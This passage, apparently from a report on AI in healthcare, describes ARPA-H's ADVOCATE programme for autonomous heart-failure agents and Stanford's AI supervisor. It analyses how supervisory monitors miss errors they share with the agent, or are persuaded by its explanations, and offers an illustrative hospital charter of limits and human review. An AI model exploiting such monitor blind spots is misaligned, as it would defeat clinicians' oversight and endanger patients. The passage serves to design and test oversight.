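ADVOCATE is the most ambitious American attempt to take an agent through these stages. The four-year, $62.7 million programme is run by ARPA-H, a government agency that funds health research, and aims to produce an FDA-authorised agent that cares for people with heart failure between visits. According to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* page, the agent should be able to adjust appointments, medications, diet and exercise autonomously. Nearly half of American counties have no cardiologist, and many patients therefore wait a long time for such adjustments. But some heart-failure drugs can damage the kidneys or lower blood pressure too far, so adjusting them is riskier than repeating an old prescription.

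| Task | Team | Plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient-facing agent | Atman Health | A clinical decision engine with a voice interface that chooses the most useful questions |
| Patient-facing agent | Tempus AI | An extension of its Olivia health app that analyses changes in the patient's health more deeply |
| Patient-facing agent | UpDoc | A conversational model whose proposed actions must pass a clinician-built set of rules |
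| Supervisory agent | Stanford University | Software that monitors the patient-facing agents after deployment |
| Use in health systems | Duke University | Tests across five health systems and rural sites, on two brands of record system |
| Use in health systems | Kaiser Permanente | Deployment across 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics |

The developers of the patient-facing agents must apply to the FDA within 24 months of receiving their contracts. Kaiser plans to test the agents in shadow mode and then in randomised trials, which could provide the evidence about patients' health that Utah's pilots still lack. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, rather than the developers, will evaluate the technology and the clinical results.

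ARPA-H predicts that success would save $28 billion a year on heart failure alone. That figure depends on the agents working and health systems adopting them widely, and no one has yet demonstrated either.

### When a second AI adds safety

Stanford's AI supervisor will check the agents in three stages, each needing more computing power than the last. It will filter out unusual cases, screen them against rules, and then have an auditing agent research the remaining doubts and give its reasons. The FDA has also asked whether supervisory agents could do some of the monitoring after release. Unlike a human reviewer, a second AI can check every case at any hour without getting tired. How much safety it adds depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first.

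Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and a supervising system catches 90% of the errors it has the information to detect. If it has the information to detect all 100, ten remain. But if 40 of the errors happen because a kidney result is missing from the record that both systems read, the supervisor catches 54 of the other 60 and none of the 40, leaving 46. A second supervisor of the same kind would reduce the total only to about 41, whereas connecting the laboratory to the record could prevent most of the 40.

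Two AIs are likely to share errors if they use the same underlying model, read the same records or were trained on the same flawed examples. A supervisor that reads the agent's explanation may also be persuaded by it, as doctors are. Supervision is more useful when the second system has something the first lacks, such as pharmacy data, a fixed rule or a view of all the patients at once. For example, if an agent doubles its renewals of one drug overnight, the change shows only in the total. The first two stages of Stanford's design may therefore catch errors that a second language model would miss. The auditing agent is more likely to miss the same errors as the first agent, unless it uses a different model and can look up other information.

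The Johns Hopkins evaluators could measure this directly by having doctors with full medical records find the agents' real errors, then counting how many the supervisor caught. Testing the supervisor only on invented errors would probably overstate how many it catches, because people tend to invent errors that are easy to recognise.

A supervisor also raises false alarms. If it flags 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions, it sends 198 of them to a human along with the real errors. A hospital can let the supervisor pause an action or call a person, since a mistaken pause usually does little harm. The hospital shouldn't let it approve actions that the agent's own limits forbid, or count its approval as a human review.

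### A charter for one workflow

Before software starts to act, the hospital should put the rules for it on one page that staff and patients can read. The charter below covers metformin renewals at an invented hospital. The numbers are illustrative, and each hospital would need to choose its own.

| Item | What the hospital commits to |
| --- | --- |
| Permitted actions | The software may ask the patient questions, renew the same dose of metformin for up to 90 days, or send the request to a doctor. Its account can't do anything else. |
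| Hard stops | It can't renew without a kidney test from the past six months, if the result is below the limit our doctors set, if the patient has been in hospital since the last renewal, or if the laboratory connection is down. |
| Delay and cap | Renewals go to the pharmacy at noon the next day. The patient and their doctor get a notice at once and can stop the renewal. A doctor handles urgent requests the same day. The software stops after 60 renewals a day. |
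| Named owner | The head of the diabetes clinic owns this workflow and controls the budget for reviewers. The owner, the deputy or the doctor on duty can switch the software off without asking anyone. The developer can't change any limit on this page. |
| Moving forward | Doctors approve the first 1,000 renewals in advance. If they find no more than five errors and no serious harm, they check the next 1,000 by noon the next day, before release. If those meet the same standard, doctors check a random 10%, plus every renewal for any patient group with fewer than 300 cases. |
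| Moving back | Prior review resumes after ten errors in any 1,000 checked renewals, three errors in a month's sample, one serious injury that the software may have caused, or any model update that hasn't passed our tests. |
| Monitoring | Reviewers see the full medical record and don't work for the developer. Each month we plant 20 errors to test them, and look for hospital admissions within 30 days of a renewal. We rerun 600 stored cases of patients with failing kidneys before every update. |
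| Incident reporting | Patients and staff can report a problem by phone or online. The owner replies within two working days. After a serious injury, we switch the software off that day, tell the patient what happened, give them the logs, and notify the developer and any regulator that requires a report. We publish the number of errors and injuries every three months. |
| Compensation | If a renewal by the software injures a patient, the hospital pays for the losses without asking the patient to prove negligence. It then settles with the developer, which must carry insurance that covers AI. Patients give up no legal rights by using the service. |
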